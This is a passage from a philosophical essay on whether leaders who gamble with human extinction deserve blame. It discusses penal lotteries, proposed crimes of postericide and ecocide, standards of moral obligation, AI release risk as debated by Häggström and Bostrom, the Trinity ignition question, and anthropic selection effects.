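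Given this much disagreement, the law is weak evidence that people who cause deaths deserve more blame. The rules that treat failed and successful attempts alike are also little help in judging the twins, because an attempt normally requires aiming at the result or at least believing it will follow. The leaders neither wanted nor expected extinction, so they fall under the offences in which a death makes the most legal difference.

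### Lewis's penal lottery

In a 1989 paper, David Lewis suggested a way to defend unequal punishment without claiming that the unlucky are guiltier. He imagined a country where everyone convicted of trying to kill someone has to draw lots. Those who lose receive the full penalty for murder, and those who win get off lightly. Their sentences are very different, but in a sense they all receive the same punishment, which is exposure to a risk of the full penalty.

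Lewis suggests that punishing murder more than attempted murder amounts to a disguised lottery, in which the offender's odds of receiving the full penalty match the danger he created. To make the punishment fit the crime in this way, a court could openly re-enact the shooting with a dummy in place of the victim and impose the full penalty only if the bullet hit. But the crime itself was already a shooting with the right odds, and if the court uses that result instead, it is doing what courts do now.

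The same reasoning extends to recklessness. Suppose people who play Russian roulette on a sleeping woman get twelve years in prison if she dies and nothing if she lives. Since the chance of killing her is one in six, each of them faces an expected sentence of two years when he pulls the trigger, the same as if everyone got two years. Unequal sentences are therefore compatible with equal blame, so someone can believe that the twins are equally guilty without thinking that ordinary criminal law contradicts this.

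Lewis left open whether the lottery is fair. Most of us would be appalled by a judge who tossed a coin to decide between one year and ten for two equally guilty people. If we object to the coin, it is hard to see why we should let the sentence depend on whether a bullet hits, which has no more to do with what either offender deserves. A defender can reply that both offenders had the same chance, but like the earlier appeal to expected desert, this persuades only people who think equal prospects are enough for fairness.

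Lewis's lottery cannot work for extinction. A law that punished only the gambles that ended in extinction would never punish anyone, because no court would survive to apply it. The leaders do face the same one-in-six risk of death that they impose, but that risk can hardly be their punishment, as it would be in a natural version of Lewis's scheme, because their victims face it too.

The law can impose an expected punishment only by punishing survivors. If the leaders had a five-in-six chance of surviving, an expected sentence of two years would require sentencing them to 2.4 years whenever they survived. This reverses the usual pattern, in which people whose gamble kills no one get the lighter sentence.

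### Postericide

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon has proposed an international crime, postericide, that would apply to survivors. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon 2017) defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

McKinnon judges near extinction by whether there is an "extinction mechanism", a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued, and not simply by how few people are left. If a particle accelerator were going to destroy the Earth tomorrow, humanity would be near extinction today, even though its population had not fallen. A few thousand early humans in east Africa could easily have died out, although nothing was about to kill them, but a similar number might be quite secure in future if technology reliably managed their reproduction. A person or group meets the conduct element of the crime by creating an extinction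 mechanism or making an existing one worse. Probably only states, large companies and similar bodies could do this, so courts would need principles for deciding which individuals are liable for what the group did.

The mental element can be either intention or recklessness. McKinnon follows the legal philosopher Antony Duff in saying that people who aim to put others in danger attack them, while people who knowingly disregard the danger endanger them. The leaders of both civilisations were reckless, because they knew the odds and went ahead.

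She models postericide on drink-driving. A prosecutor has to show only that the driver drove with more than a certain amount of alcohol in his blood, not that he nearly killed anyone. Legislators set that limit by looking at how often such drivers kill people and deciding how much risk is acceptable. For postericide, the prosecutor would have to show that the conduct was of a type that creates or worsens an extinction mechanism, and it would be no defence that everyone was still alive.

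The comparison is weak in one respect, because legislators can count road deaths but have no past human extinctions to count. The twins' leaders couldn't use this as a defence, since they know their odds. In real cases, a court would have to rely on how well people understood the mechanism that could cause extinction. McKinnon borrows conditions from the philosopher Henry Shue for acting on such dangers without a precise probability.

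McKinnon bases the crime on human security rather than on how terrible extinction would be. Human security includes safety from violence, hunger and disease, and also a reliable prospect of remaining safe, because freedom from violence is worth little to someone who may soon lose it. Others have explained why extinction would be so terrible. Parfit thought the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent. Samuel Scheffler argues that many of our projects would lose their point if we knew humanity would end soon after our own deaths. McKinnon allows that some view of this kind may be true, but doubts that international criminal law exists to protect such things as the progress of knowledge.

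She prefers to treat security as a public good that people need in order to enjoy their rights, rather than something each individual owes to every other. Treating it as an individual duty would have strange results. If most people peacefully decided to stop having children, humanity would approach extinction, and each childless person would apparently be violating everybody's right to security, including their own. They might even have a duty to have children.

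The appeal to security explains well why it is wrong to create slow dangers. In one of McKinnon's examples, a president wrecks an agreement on climate change, and later generations inherit a world seven degrees hotter. In another, a company cools the planet with particles in the stratosphere and then collapses, and temperatures shoot up. In both cases, people live for a long time in worsening conditions. But the twins' gamble might be over in a second and leave the survivors richer and safer, which brings back the objection that nobody is worse off. McKinnon could answer that the law should forbid a type of conduct even though some instances do no damage, as it does with drink-driving. She could also say that people are not secure if their leaders are willing to gamble secretly with the public's lives, even if the last gamble went well.

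Larry May's theory of international crime would exclude postericide, because it requires attackers to target people as members of a group, such as an ethnic or religious one. An extinction gamble endangers people simply as human beings. McKinnon regards this exclusion as a fault in May's theory, and it would be odd if endangering one nation could be an international crime but endangering all of them could not. She finds more support in Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman, who require only that violations of basic rights be widespread or systematic. She also draws on Duff, who sees a trial as a way for a community to call wrongdoers to account. For international crimes, that community is humanity. McKinnon says that present people could be accountable both to future people and to each other. If Kumar is right about people who never come to exist, accountability to each other is the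 safer basis when the danger is extinction.

She also concedes that international law has no precedent for the crime of endangerment she proposes, although torture is already a crime whatever results from it. Kate Mackintosh, an international lawyer, disagrees, writing in *200 Words to Save the Planet* that liability for endangerment "features in other international crimes". The statute of the International Criminal Court does make it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive damage, and the crime is complete when the attack begins. This is a precedent for convicting people when no harm results, but it doesn't cover people who knew only that there was a one-in-six chance of damage.

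McKinnon leaves much unsettled, including what would excuse a defendant and how severe the punishment should be. She also admits that the law could increase the danger if rich and powerful people responded by hiding what they were doing.

### Ecocide and omnicide

Mackintosh was deputy co-chair of a panel of lawyers that drafted a legal definition of ecocide in 2021. It covers "unlawful or wanton acts" by people who know that their acts are substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. An act is wanton if it recklessly disregards damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. Like postericide, ecocide consists in creating the danger, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that any damage followed.

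The surviving leaders might still escape conviction for ecocide. A one-in-six chance of extinction may or may not be the "substantial likelihood" that the definition requires, and a one-in-a-thousand chance probably isn't, although it would be an appalling risk to take for money. The definition also covers grave effects on human life only as part of some harm to the environment, so an engineered disease that killed every human and harmed nothing else might fall outside it.

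Critics worry that the mental element could cover too much or too little. The International Criminal Court usually requires defendants to have been virtually certain of the result, so its judges may think it unfair to convict people for knowingly taking a risk. Yet a defendant who sincerely believed that a dangerous project was good for the environment might escape conviction even under this lower standard.

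Proposals for a crime of omnicide are narrower in another way, because they define it as the intentional destruction of humanity. Nobody could stand trial for the completed crime, so in practice the law would apply to attempts and conspiracies. A court could convict members of a sect who tried to kill everyone and failed. The law would not apply to either of the twins, whose leaders hoped everyone would live. A crime of reckless omnicide would apply to them, much as manslaughter covers some killings that are not murder, but it would be very close to postericide.

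Of these proposals, ecocide has made the most progress with governments. Belgium added it to its new criminal code in February 2024, and that September Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding it to the statute of the International Criminal Court. Such changes are slow. Mackintosh notes that the court's crime of aggression took seven years to come into effect after states agreed on its wording. Postericide and omnicide remain proposals by scholars, so a government that risked extinction and avoided it would still have little to fear from an international court.

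## Was the gamble unjustified when it was made?

Any court that tried the surviving leaders would have to decide whether their gamble was unjustified when they took it. The puzzle of the twin civilisations starts from the premise that it was. Real leaders would probably deny this, and if they were right, neither twin would be to blame.

### Three standards and three drugs

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman (2008) compares three standards for what someone ought to do. On the Objective View, you ought to do what is in fact best. On the Subjective View, you ought to do what you believe is best. On the Prospective View, which he defends, you ought to do what is best given the evidence available to you.

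Zimmerman distinguishes the three views with a variation on Frank Jackson's story about Jill, a doctor whose patient has a skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best for the patient, Jill believes that B would be best, and the available evidence supports C. On the Objective View, she ought to prescribe A; on the Subjective View, B; and on the Prospective View, C. Zimmerman points out that Jill would find it useless to be told that all three views are right, each in a different sense of "ought", because she has to prescribe one drug.

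The survivors' gamble made people richer and killed nobody, so its actual result was better than that of refusing. On the Objective View, the survivors may therefore have done nothing wrong, while the destroyed civilisation did something terribly wrong by making the same choice. The view doesn't require this conclusion, because Zimmerman lets each moral theory define "best". If the best act is the one that most respects people's rights, and citizens have a right that nobody gamble with their lives, the gamble was wrong even though it succeeded. But anyone who ranks acts purely by their consequences has to say, on this view, that the survivors acted rightly.

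The philosopher W. D. Ross held the Objective View in 1930 but had given it up by 1939. One of his reasons was that doing what is in fact best can be quite unreasonable. In Zimmerman's illustration, Jill throws a cloth over the three drugs and picks one without looking. Even if she happens to pick A, she hardly seems to have treated her patient as she should. The survivors' leaders also chose blindly, and they knew their choice had a one-in-six chance of causing extinction.

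A defender of the Objective View can reply that Jill deserves blame for how she chose, although she gave the right drug. Zimmerman describes a long-running dispute over whether ignorance changes what we ought to do or only how people should judge us for what we do. On the second view, the survivors could have acted rightly and still be blameworthy, so even the Objective View, the standard most favorable to them, doesn't clear them of blame. The leaders also couldn't have used that standard beforehand, because they would have needed to know the result.

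The Subjective View gives guidance, but it allows wishful thinking to justify an act. A review of Zimmerman's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a reviewer whose unjustified bias against an author convinces him he ought to write an inaccurate and inflammatory review. According to the Subjective View, he ought to write it. Similarly, a government that had talked itself into believing the risk of extinction was one in a million might be obliged to gamble.

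The Prospective View avoids both problems, but Zimmerman's first version of it is flawed. On that version, people should do whatever is *probably* the best option. The twins' gamble would pass this test, because it had a five-in-six chance of turning out better than refusing. But the test gives the wrong answer in Jackson's original story, where Jill should obviously prescribe the safe drug even though it is certain not to be the best. Zimmerman therefore moves to a version that weights the value of each possible result by its probability. This is much more plausible, but it leaves open how to do the weighting when one of the results is extinction.

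### Evidence nobody gathered

The review criticises Zimmerman for never explaining what makes evidence "available", and he admits he has little to say about it. This hardly matters for the twins, since their leaders believed what their evidence supported. But suppose scientists in a third civilisation propose a study that would put the risk at one in six. The government cancels the study, and the evidence already in its files suggests a risk of one in a million. Whether the gamble is justified may then depend on whether the available evidence includes what the study would have found.

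Condemning the government for cancelling the study seems simpler, since its later ignorance would then be its own fault and no excuse. Zimmerman agrees that people can be culpable for their ignorance, but he thinks this is much rarer than we suppose. He argues that someone who does wrong without realising it is to blame only if they are to blame for not realising it. That requires some control over their ignorance, usually through something they did earlier, such as cancelling a study. But they are to blame for the earlier act only if they knew *it* was wrong, or if they are to blame, in the same way, for not knowing. So every chain of blame must begin with something the person believed to be wrong when they did it. Zimmerman calls this the Origination Thesis, and Philosophy News quotes him describing the view as "pretty radical".

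On this thesis, if the ministers cancelled the study to save money, and it never occurred to them that this was wrong, they are to blame neither for cancelling it nor for the gamble that followed. The thesis could excuse even the twins' leaders, who knew the odds. If they sincerely thought that growth was worth a one-in-six risk of extinction, they didn't believe they were doing wrong. We could then blame them only if we found an earlier act that they knew was wrong and that led them to think so.

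The review suggests several ways to resist Zimmerman's argument. He claims that ignorance rarely has a guilty origin and accepts that this is an empirical matter, but he doesn't defend it. We might also blame people for becoming the kind of people who don't ask. The most useful suggestion comes from Thomas Aquinas, who held that ignorance doesn't excuse someone who would have acted the same way without it. If the government would have gambled even after reading that the risk was one in six, its ignorance didn't affect the decision and can hardly excuse it.

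Talbert's account of blame supports the same conclusion. A minister who doesn't bother to find out whether a machine will kill eight billion people shows very little concern for them, even if it never occurs to him that he is doing wrong. It is harder to say how much investigation is enough. Nobody expects Jill to run a clinical trial for a skin complaint, and we should expect far more from a government that might end the world. But no study removes all doubt, so even a conscientious government has to stop investigating at some point and decide.

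### Eight thousand expected deaths

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines sitting in a taxi with two members of his family as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Anyone sensible would refuse, but nobody would object if the chance were 10⁻³⁰, which is far smaller than the risks we take whenever we cross a street. The limit of acceptable risk must lie somewhere in between, and Häggström asks where it lies for the release of an AI model that might kill everyone on Earth.

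One approach is to work out the expected number of deaths. If the risk is one in a million, this is:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He thinks the calculation deserves serious weight, but he won't treat it as decisive because it multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss. Pascal's wager similarly relies on the idea that even a small chance of heaven should outweigh everything else. Zimmerman raises the same difficulty for his own view, since some prospects may be so bad that they outweigh every other consideration, however unlikely they are.

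Counting future people makes the difficulty worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in future, which turns 8,000 expected deaths into 10 billion. On some of his larger estimates, which allow for settling other galaxies, a risk of 10⁻³⁰ would mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, given that chance meetings and wrong turns in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. If we took such calculations literally, we could not justify even crossing a street.

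This objection doesn't help the twins, because one in six is not a tiny probability. We can distrust the expected-deaths calculation for one-in-a-million risks and still accept it for a one-in-six risk, where it gives 1.3 billion expected deaths.

The sum also counts only the deaths that the gamble might cause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. The eight thousand expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction equal a little over an hour of those deaths. If a technology could end most deaths, getting it a day sooner would save far more people in expectation than that risk would kill. Deaths are a crude unit, since a child loses more than a ninety-year-old does, but an expected-deaths test can recommend a gamble as well as forbid one.

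### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction we would accept in exchange for what advanced AI might bring. He puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström expects some readers to find this shockingly large, but he also reports Aaronson's reason, that AI might save us from the many other things that threaten to wipe us out. The twins accepted a risk more than eight times as high, and they hoped only to get richer.

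Häggström warns against applying the figure separately to each new AI model. If a 2 per cent risk is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next one too, and for every release by a competitor. After 35 releases, the chance that humanity is still alive would be:

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

Keeping the total risk to 2 per cent over 35 releases would limit each release to a risk of about one in 1,700. Annual risks add up in the same way. McKinnon mentions that the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which comes to about 9.5 per cent over a century.

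These sums treat the risk at each step as independent, but the risks could be linked. If AI of this general kind is either deadly or harmless, and nobody yet knows which, the total might stay close to 2 per cent however many models companies released. But a company would need evidence for this before relying on it, and a more powerful model could have dangers that earlier ones lacked. Häggström's warning therefore seems right as a default. A limit on risk should cover the whole course of action, and anyone who wants to apply the full limit to each step separately should have to explain why the risks don't add up.

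He doesn't state his own Faust parameter, but he puts it far below the current risk, which he thinks is well into double digits. That is in line with the 10 or 20 per cent that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes to AI researchers. He accepts that people can contest his estimate, but he thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before releasing a model, that the risk is small. This rule would also cover the government that cancelled its study, because a lack of evidence is a reason to wait if the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to gamble.

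### Shue's three conditions

All these tests need at least a rough probability, and Dupuy is not alone in doubting that we can usually find one. Henry Shue, whose conditions McKinnon borrows, argues that we can sometimes do without. As she explains, he thinks that once a danger is more than minimally likely, we should ignore any further questions about its probability if three conditions hold:

1. The possible losses are massive.
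2. The losses are significantly likely, even if nobody can say how likely, because we understand well how they would come about and the conditions for them are building up.
3. Prevention would not cost too much, given the size of the possible losses and the other important demands on our resources.

The twins' gamble meets all three conditions. It could have killed everyone, the leaders understood the danger well enough to put a number on it, and they could have prevented it by giving up only the chance to become richer.

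The second condition protects Shue from Pascal's problem by excluding merely imagined dangers, but it also makes the test hard to apply to new technologies. McKinnon puts climate change and nuclear winter among the dangers whose mechanisms we know from sound theory or evidence. She puts AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology among those we understand much less well. It would be perverse if a government could escape criticism by understanding a danger badly. But while we can ignore the exact probability of a danger that meets Shue's conditions, it doesn't follow that we can ignore every danger that fails to meet them. For those dangers, we need another test, such as Häggström's burden of proof.

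### Permission from eight billion people

The taxi driver at least asked his passengers, but Häggström points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. A doctor needs a patient's informed consent, and one could argue that anyone who risks other people's lives needs theirs.

Requiring informed consent from everyone would give each person a veto over any project that affected the whole world, and Häggström accepts that technological progress would stop. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that we shouldn't call anything weaker "informed consent", because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical notion doesn't suit decisions of this size. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters know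 about the subject. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he says that we should ask for at least the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

Suppose the twins had held such a vote and 60 per cent had supported the gamble. That would have removed one serious complaint, that the leaders acted without asking anyone. But 3.2 billion people would have voted against it and faced the same one-in-six chance of death as everyone else. Democracies do impose risks on people who voted against the policies that create them, such as building roads and power stations. Those risks are usually far smaller, and the losing side can try to reverse the decision at the next election, which it can't do after extinction. Young children couldn't vote. A majority might be necessary for such a gamble, but it seems doubtful that 60 per cent would be enough.

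A veto would also harm some people. If one healthy person could block a technology that might cure fatal diseases, people dying of those diseases would lose a chance they might gladly have taken. Refusing to save someone can need a justification, even though it is not the same as killing them, and the best argument for gambling starts from this point.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom's paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks building it is more like a bypass operation for someone with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, which critics often compare it to. The patient might die during the operation, but without it he will die soon anyway, and if it succeeds he may have many more healthy years. Similarly, everyone now alive is going to die, and superintelligence might find treatments for ageing and disease.

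His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's chance of dying each year to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about another 1,400. Suppose that launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching increases life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

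The same reasoning is surprisingly favourable to the twins. With a one-in-six risk, success would only have to raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to just over 48, or make their lives more than 20 per cent better without lengthening them. A great increase in wealth might improve lives that much, at least for the poor. So a gamble presented in the puzzle as obviously unjustified could be justified, and anyone who finds this absurd has to say where the reasoning goes wrong.

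Some people will blame the generation for its attitude to risk. Bostrom says few of us would toss a coin to decide between doubling our remaining years and dying at once. His more complicated models account for this reluctance, and he finds that it makes waiting more attractive but doesn't change his overall conclusion.

The simple model also leaves out the option of gambling later, when the risk may be lower. Bostrom gives a formula for the best delay when people count all future years equally:

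*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. Suppose the risk starts at one in six and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, so that *r* is about 0.22. The best delay is then about 2.4 years, when the risk is just under 10 per cent. If the twins could have made their technology safer at that rate, launching at once was a mistake even by Bostrom's standard. But under the same formula, they should still accept nearly a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

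In most of his models, the best delay is months or a few years at most, because people keep dying in the meantime. He also thinks researchers will learn most about safety once they have the finished system to test. His advice is to move quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pause before using it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work towards the military or less scrupulous developers, or gradually becoming a permanent ban.

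The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, who have a few decades to lose and perhaps centuries to gain. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the question from an impersonal perspective as well, which would include future generations, but left this for future work that may never get done. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of advanced AI against other threats to humanity's survival and found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. He was surprised that the figure was so high, but it is far below 97 per cent. He also noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks.

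Häggström's reply in *Full speed ahead!* begins with the generations the model leaves out. He also doubts that living people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks that if we asked ordinary people what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would find the question crazy and wouldn't agree even to 1 per cent. This is a guess, but a survey could test it. An admirer of the model might answer that people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström regards that answer as a kind of paternalism. Finally, he complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent".

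The lack of consent seems the most serious weakness in the comparison with surgery. A heart patient normally decides whether to have the operation. A surgeon who operated on eight billion people without asking them would wrong them even if the odds were in their favour, and the odds would not favour them all equally. By Bostrom's own account, people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are young, healthy and comfortable, a conflict that a single average hides.

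Bostrom is still right that refusing to gamble is not safe. A civilisation that risks extinction to save people who are already dying shows more concern for others than one that takes the same risk to get richer. The surgery argument might therefore reduce the blame that some gamblers deserve, even if it doesn't justify what they do. It does much less to reduce the twins' blame, because they were not trying to cure anything.

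### What the Trinity scientists knew

In July 1945, American scientists set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had asked whether the heat of such a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy for the reaction to spread through the whole atmosphere.

In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, said that he did the calculation in 1942 and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later did more detailed work at Los Alamos. By the time of the test, Bethe said, it was absolutely clear that the reaction could not happen. His worry that morning was that a part he had helped to design might fail and the bomb might fizzle.

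Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, gave a different account to the novelist Pearl Buck. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her 1959 article, in which Compton says he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. According to Buck, the calculated figure was slightly less, so the work went on. Compton also told her that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, though Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test.

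Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". He had been slightly more cautious soon after the war, when Time reported him telling a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely". Bethe (1946), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the public's concern about chain reactions in air and water "very well taken". Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, repeated a much more alarming account, in which the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance as high as 10 per cent and nobody showed that ignition was impossible until after the test. Bethe was there, so his account probably deserves more weight, though he gave the interview nearly fifty years later.

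In LA-602, a 1946 report, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller deliberately made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, and still found that hot air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it. At the most dangerous temperature they considered, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then planned could have heated enough air to anything like that temperature. The report nevertheless ends by saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments make further work "highly desirable". Three experts therefore thought the matter deserved more work a year after the test. Their last sentence was not a warning that anyone ignored in 1945, although Häggström describes the test as going ahead despite this remaining doubt.

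The three standards lead to different verdicts on Trinity. On the Objective View, the test was not wrong on this score, since the air could not have caught fire, although the use of the bomb is a separate matter. On the Subjective View, Bethe took no gamble, while Compton, if Buck quoted him correctly, knowingly accepted a small chance of killing everyone. On the Prospective View, the verdict depends on what evidence was available, and to whom. Bethe said that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's better ones. The evidence existed within the project, but one of the people responsible for the decision apparently didn't have it, though it was presumably his job to ask for it.

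The table applies the other tests to the twins and to Trinity, assuming the disputed figure of three in a million is correct. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945.

| Test | The twins' gamble | Trinity, at three in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1.3 billion | About 7,000 |
| Aaronson's 2 per cent limit | Fails | Passes easily |
| Shue's three conditions | All met, so the gamble is wrong whatever the exact odds | Second condition not met, because the mechanism looked less likely the better physicists understood it |
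| Consent | Leaders asked nobody | Leaders asked nobody |
| Bostrom's life-expectancy sum | Passes if lives become more than 20 per cent better | Passes if the average life becomes about an hour longer |

Even three in a million may be too precise. According to Nautilus, nobody could be certain the figures were right until the first bomb went off. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives an example of experts getting such figures wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo test expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. If one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, a result of "three in a million" can't by itself justify that much confidence. The best protection is a margin so wide that an ordinary mistake wouldn't matter. Trinity had such a margin, since an error as large as Castle Bravo's, a factor of two and a half, would still have left the bomb far too weak to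 ignite the air.

On Bethe's account, the test was not an extinction gamble, because the people who understood the danger had good grounds for dismissing it. If Matheny's version is right, the test was an appalling gamble, even though the atmosphere was never in danger.

### What better evidence could settle

Historians could resolve much of this by establishing who had seen which calculations before July 1945. Evidence could also narrow the disagreement between Häggström and Bostrom by showing how quickly safety work reduces the risk from AI, whether the risks of successive models are independent, and how likely superintelligence is to lengthen anyone's life. Surveys could show what risks people would accept for themselves, and whether the old and ill really are more willing to gamble than the young.

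But the twins' leaders already know their odds, and we can suppose they also know exactly how much better life will be if they succeed. Someone who cares only about the average prospects of people now alive could still approve of the gamble, while someone who counts future generations, or who thinks leaders need people's permission to stake their lives, could still condemn it. More research would not have resolved their disagreement, which is about what a government owes to the people it puts at risk. Seeing the result won't resolve it either, because both already knew the gamble would probably succeed.

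## What survival shows, and why survivors misjudge it

The twins' leaders knew their odds. Real leaders usually have to guess, and so do the people who judge them afterwards, who naturally treat the result as evidence of the risk. A gamble that killed everyone was probably very dangerous, and one that everyone survived was perhaps safer than its critics feared. This could explain why many of us want to blame the destroyed civilisation more, even if the deaths themselves add nothing to anybody's guilt.

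Philosophers call this the epistemic argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, we rarely know exactly what people intended or how determined they were. A gunman who kills his victim has given us some evidence that he was serious, while one who misses may have been half-hearted. If we knew that both had the same intentions and resolve, we would no longer be inclined to judge them differently. Norvin Richards applies the argument to circumstances as well. He thinks that the would-be Nazi who moved to Argentina may deserve as much blame as the one who stayed, but that we have much less evidence against him.

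When a reckless gamble kills people, we infer from the deaths that the risk was high, from the high risk that the people who took it had evidence of the danger, and from this that they cared too little about it. Any of these inferences can fail. A careful driver who hits a child may have met a danger that nobody could have foreseen. We don't need these inferences for the twin civilisations, because we already know the odds and what the leaders believed. If we still want to blame the dead civilisation more, we may be carrying over a habit from ordinary cases, where results are some evidence about the people involved.

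### One survival is weak evidence

Suppose that a different civilisation doesn't know its odds. Half its experts think the gamble carries a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, the other half think the risk is 20 per cent, and nobody has any reason to trust one group more than the other. The civilisation gambles and survives. To update on this, we weight each figure by how likely it made survival. The probability that the risk was really 20 per cent is now:

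(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.44

Survival lowers the probability that the 20 per cent estimate was right only from 50 to about 44 per cent, because a gamble with a 20 per cent risk usually ends well too. The average of the two risk estimates, weighted by their probabilities, falls from about 10 per cent to 9. A minister who said that survival had proved the pessimists wrong would be badly mistaken.

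Extinction would have been much stronger evidence. Someone watching from another planet would have become 99.5 per cent sure that the risk was 20 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, since extinction is 200 times as likely at the higher risk. So the epistemic argument gives us a reason to judge the dead harshly when we don't know what risk they took, but hardly any reason to judge the survivors leniently.

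Repeated survival is stronger evidence. If the civilisation kept taking the same gamble, the probability that the risk is the higher figure, 20 per cent, would drop below 5 per cent after fourteen survivals. But if the risk were 20 per cent, the civilisation would have only about a 4 per cent chance of surviving that many gambles, so repeating the gamble is not a sensible way to learn the risk.

How much survival should change our estimate of a risk depends on how unsure we were of that risk beforehand. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) illustrates this with two dinner parties. At the first, half of the host's revolvers are fully loaded and the other half are empty. A guest picks one at random, fires it at his own head and survives, so he knows that his gun is empty. At the second, every revolver has bullets in exactly three of its six chambers. A guest who survives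 learns nothing about his gun, because he already knew how many bullets it held.

The twins' case is like the second party, because their leaders knew that the risk was one in six. Surviving doesn't make that risk any smaller. Even the civilisation with the divided experts can't use its new estimate as an excuse, because its leaders had to choose before they had it.

### The anthropic shadow

I calculated that 44 per cent by letting the survivors count their own survival as evidence. This can look like cheating. If the gamble had failed, nobody would have been left to raise their estimate of the risk, so the people who do the calculation can only lower it. Philosophers and scientists call this an observation selection effect, a distortion of evidence that arises because only certain histories leave anyone to observe them.

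Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that we underestimate natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes because we can only look back on a history that we survived. In their example, there is an even chance of an enormous eruption in a given period, and humanity has a one-in-ten chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,100 planets like ours. On 550 of them there is no eruption. The other 550 have one, and people survive on only 55 of these. That leaves 605 planets with people, of which only 55, or one in eleven, have had an eruption. If the survivors estimated the chance of an eruption from their own history, they would put it at one in eleven when it was really one in two.

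The gap grows as the event becomes deadlier. Survivors can never find a past event that was certain to kill everybody, and for such events, Ćirković and colleagues write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They apply this to Piet Hut and Martin Rees's argument about particle colliders, which is that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than any human laboratory could reach, without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues reply that we would find the Earth intact however dangerous the collisions were. The same reasoning seems to apply to an extinction gamble, since no civilisation can look back on one it lost. If so, the survivors with the divided experts should keep their estimate at 50 per cent.

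Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this is a mistake. He argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even if we couldn't easily have had different evidence. He imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. The Martian could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out humanity, whereas no human could. But suppose humanity has survived, and the Martian and a human know the same facts about the Earth's history. It would be odd if they had to draw different conclusions about how dangerous its volcanoes are.

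We can see what has gone wrong by adding another 1,100 planets, where the chance of an eruption really is one in eleven. Of these, 1,000 have no eruption and the other 100 have one, which people survive on ten planets. If you live on one of the 2,200 planets and find no eruption in its past, yours could be any of 1,000 safer planets or 550 dangerous ones, and those are the odds you should give that it is one of the safer ones. A Martian who learned that your planet had never had an eruption would give the same odds.

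Ćirković and colleagues asked what survivors will find if the danger is one in two. Survivors have to reason in the other direction, from what they find to how great the danger is. Even before they look at any records, their survival is evidence that they live on one of the safer planets, because people survive on 1,010 of those and on only 605 of the dangerous ones. Thomas shows that this evidence cancels out the bias that worried Ćirković and colleagues.

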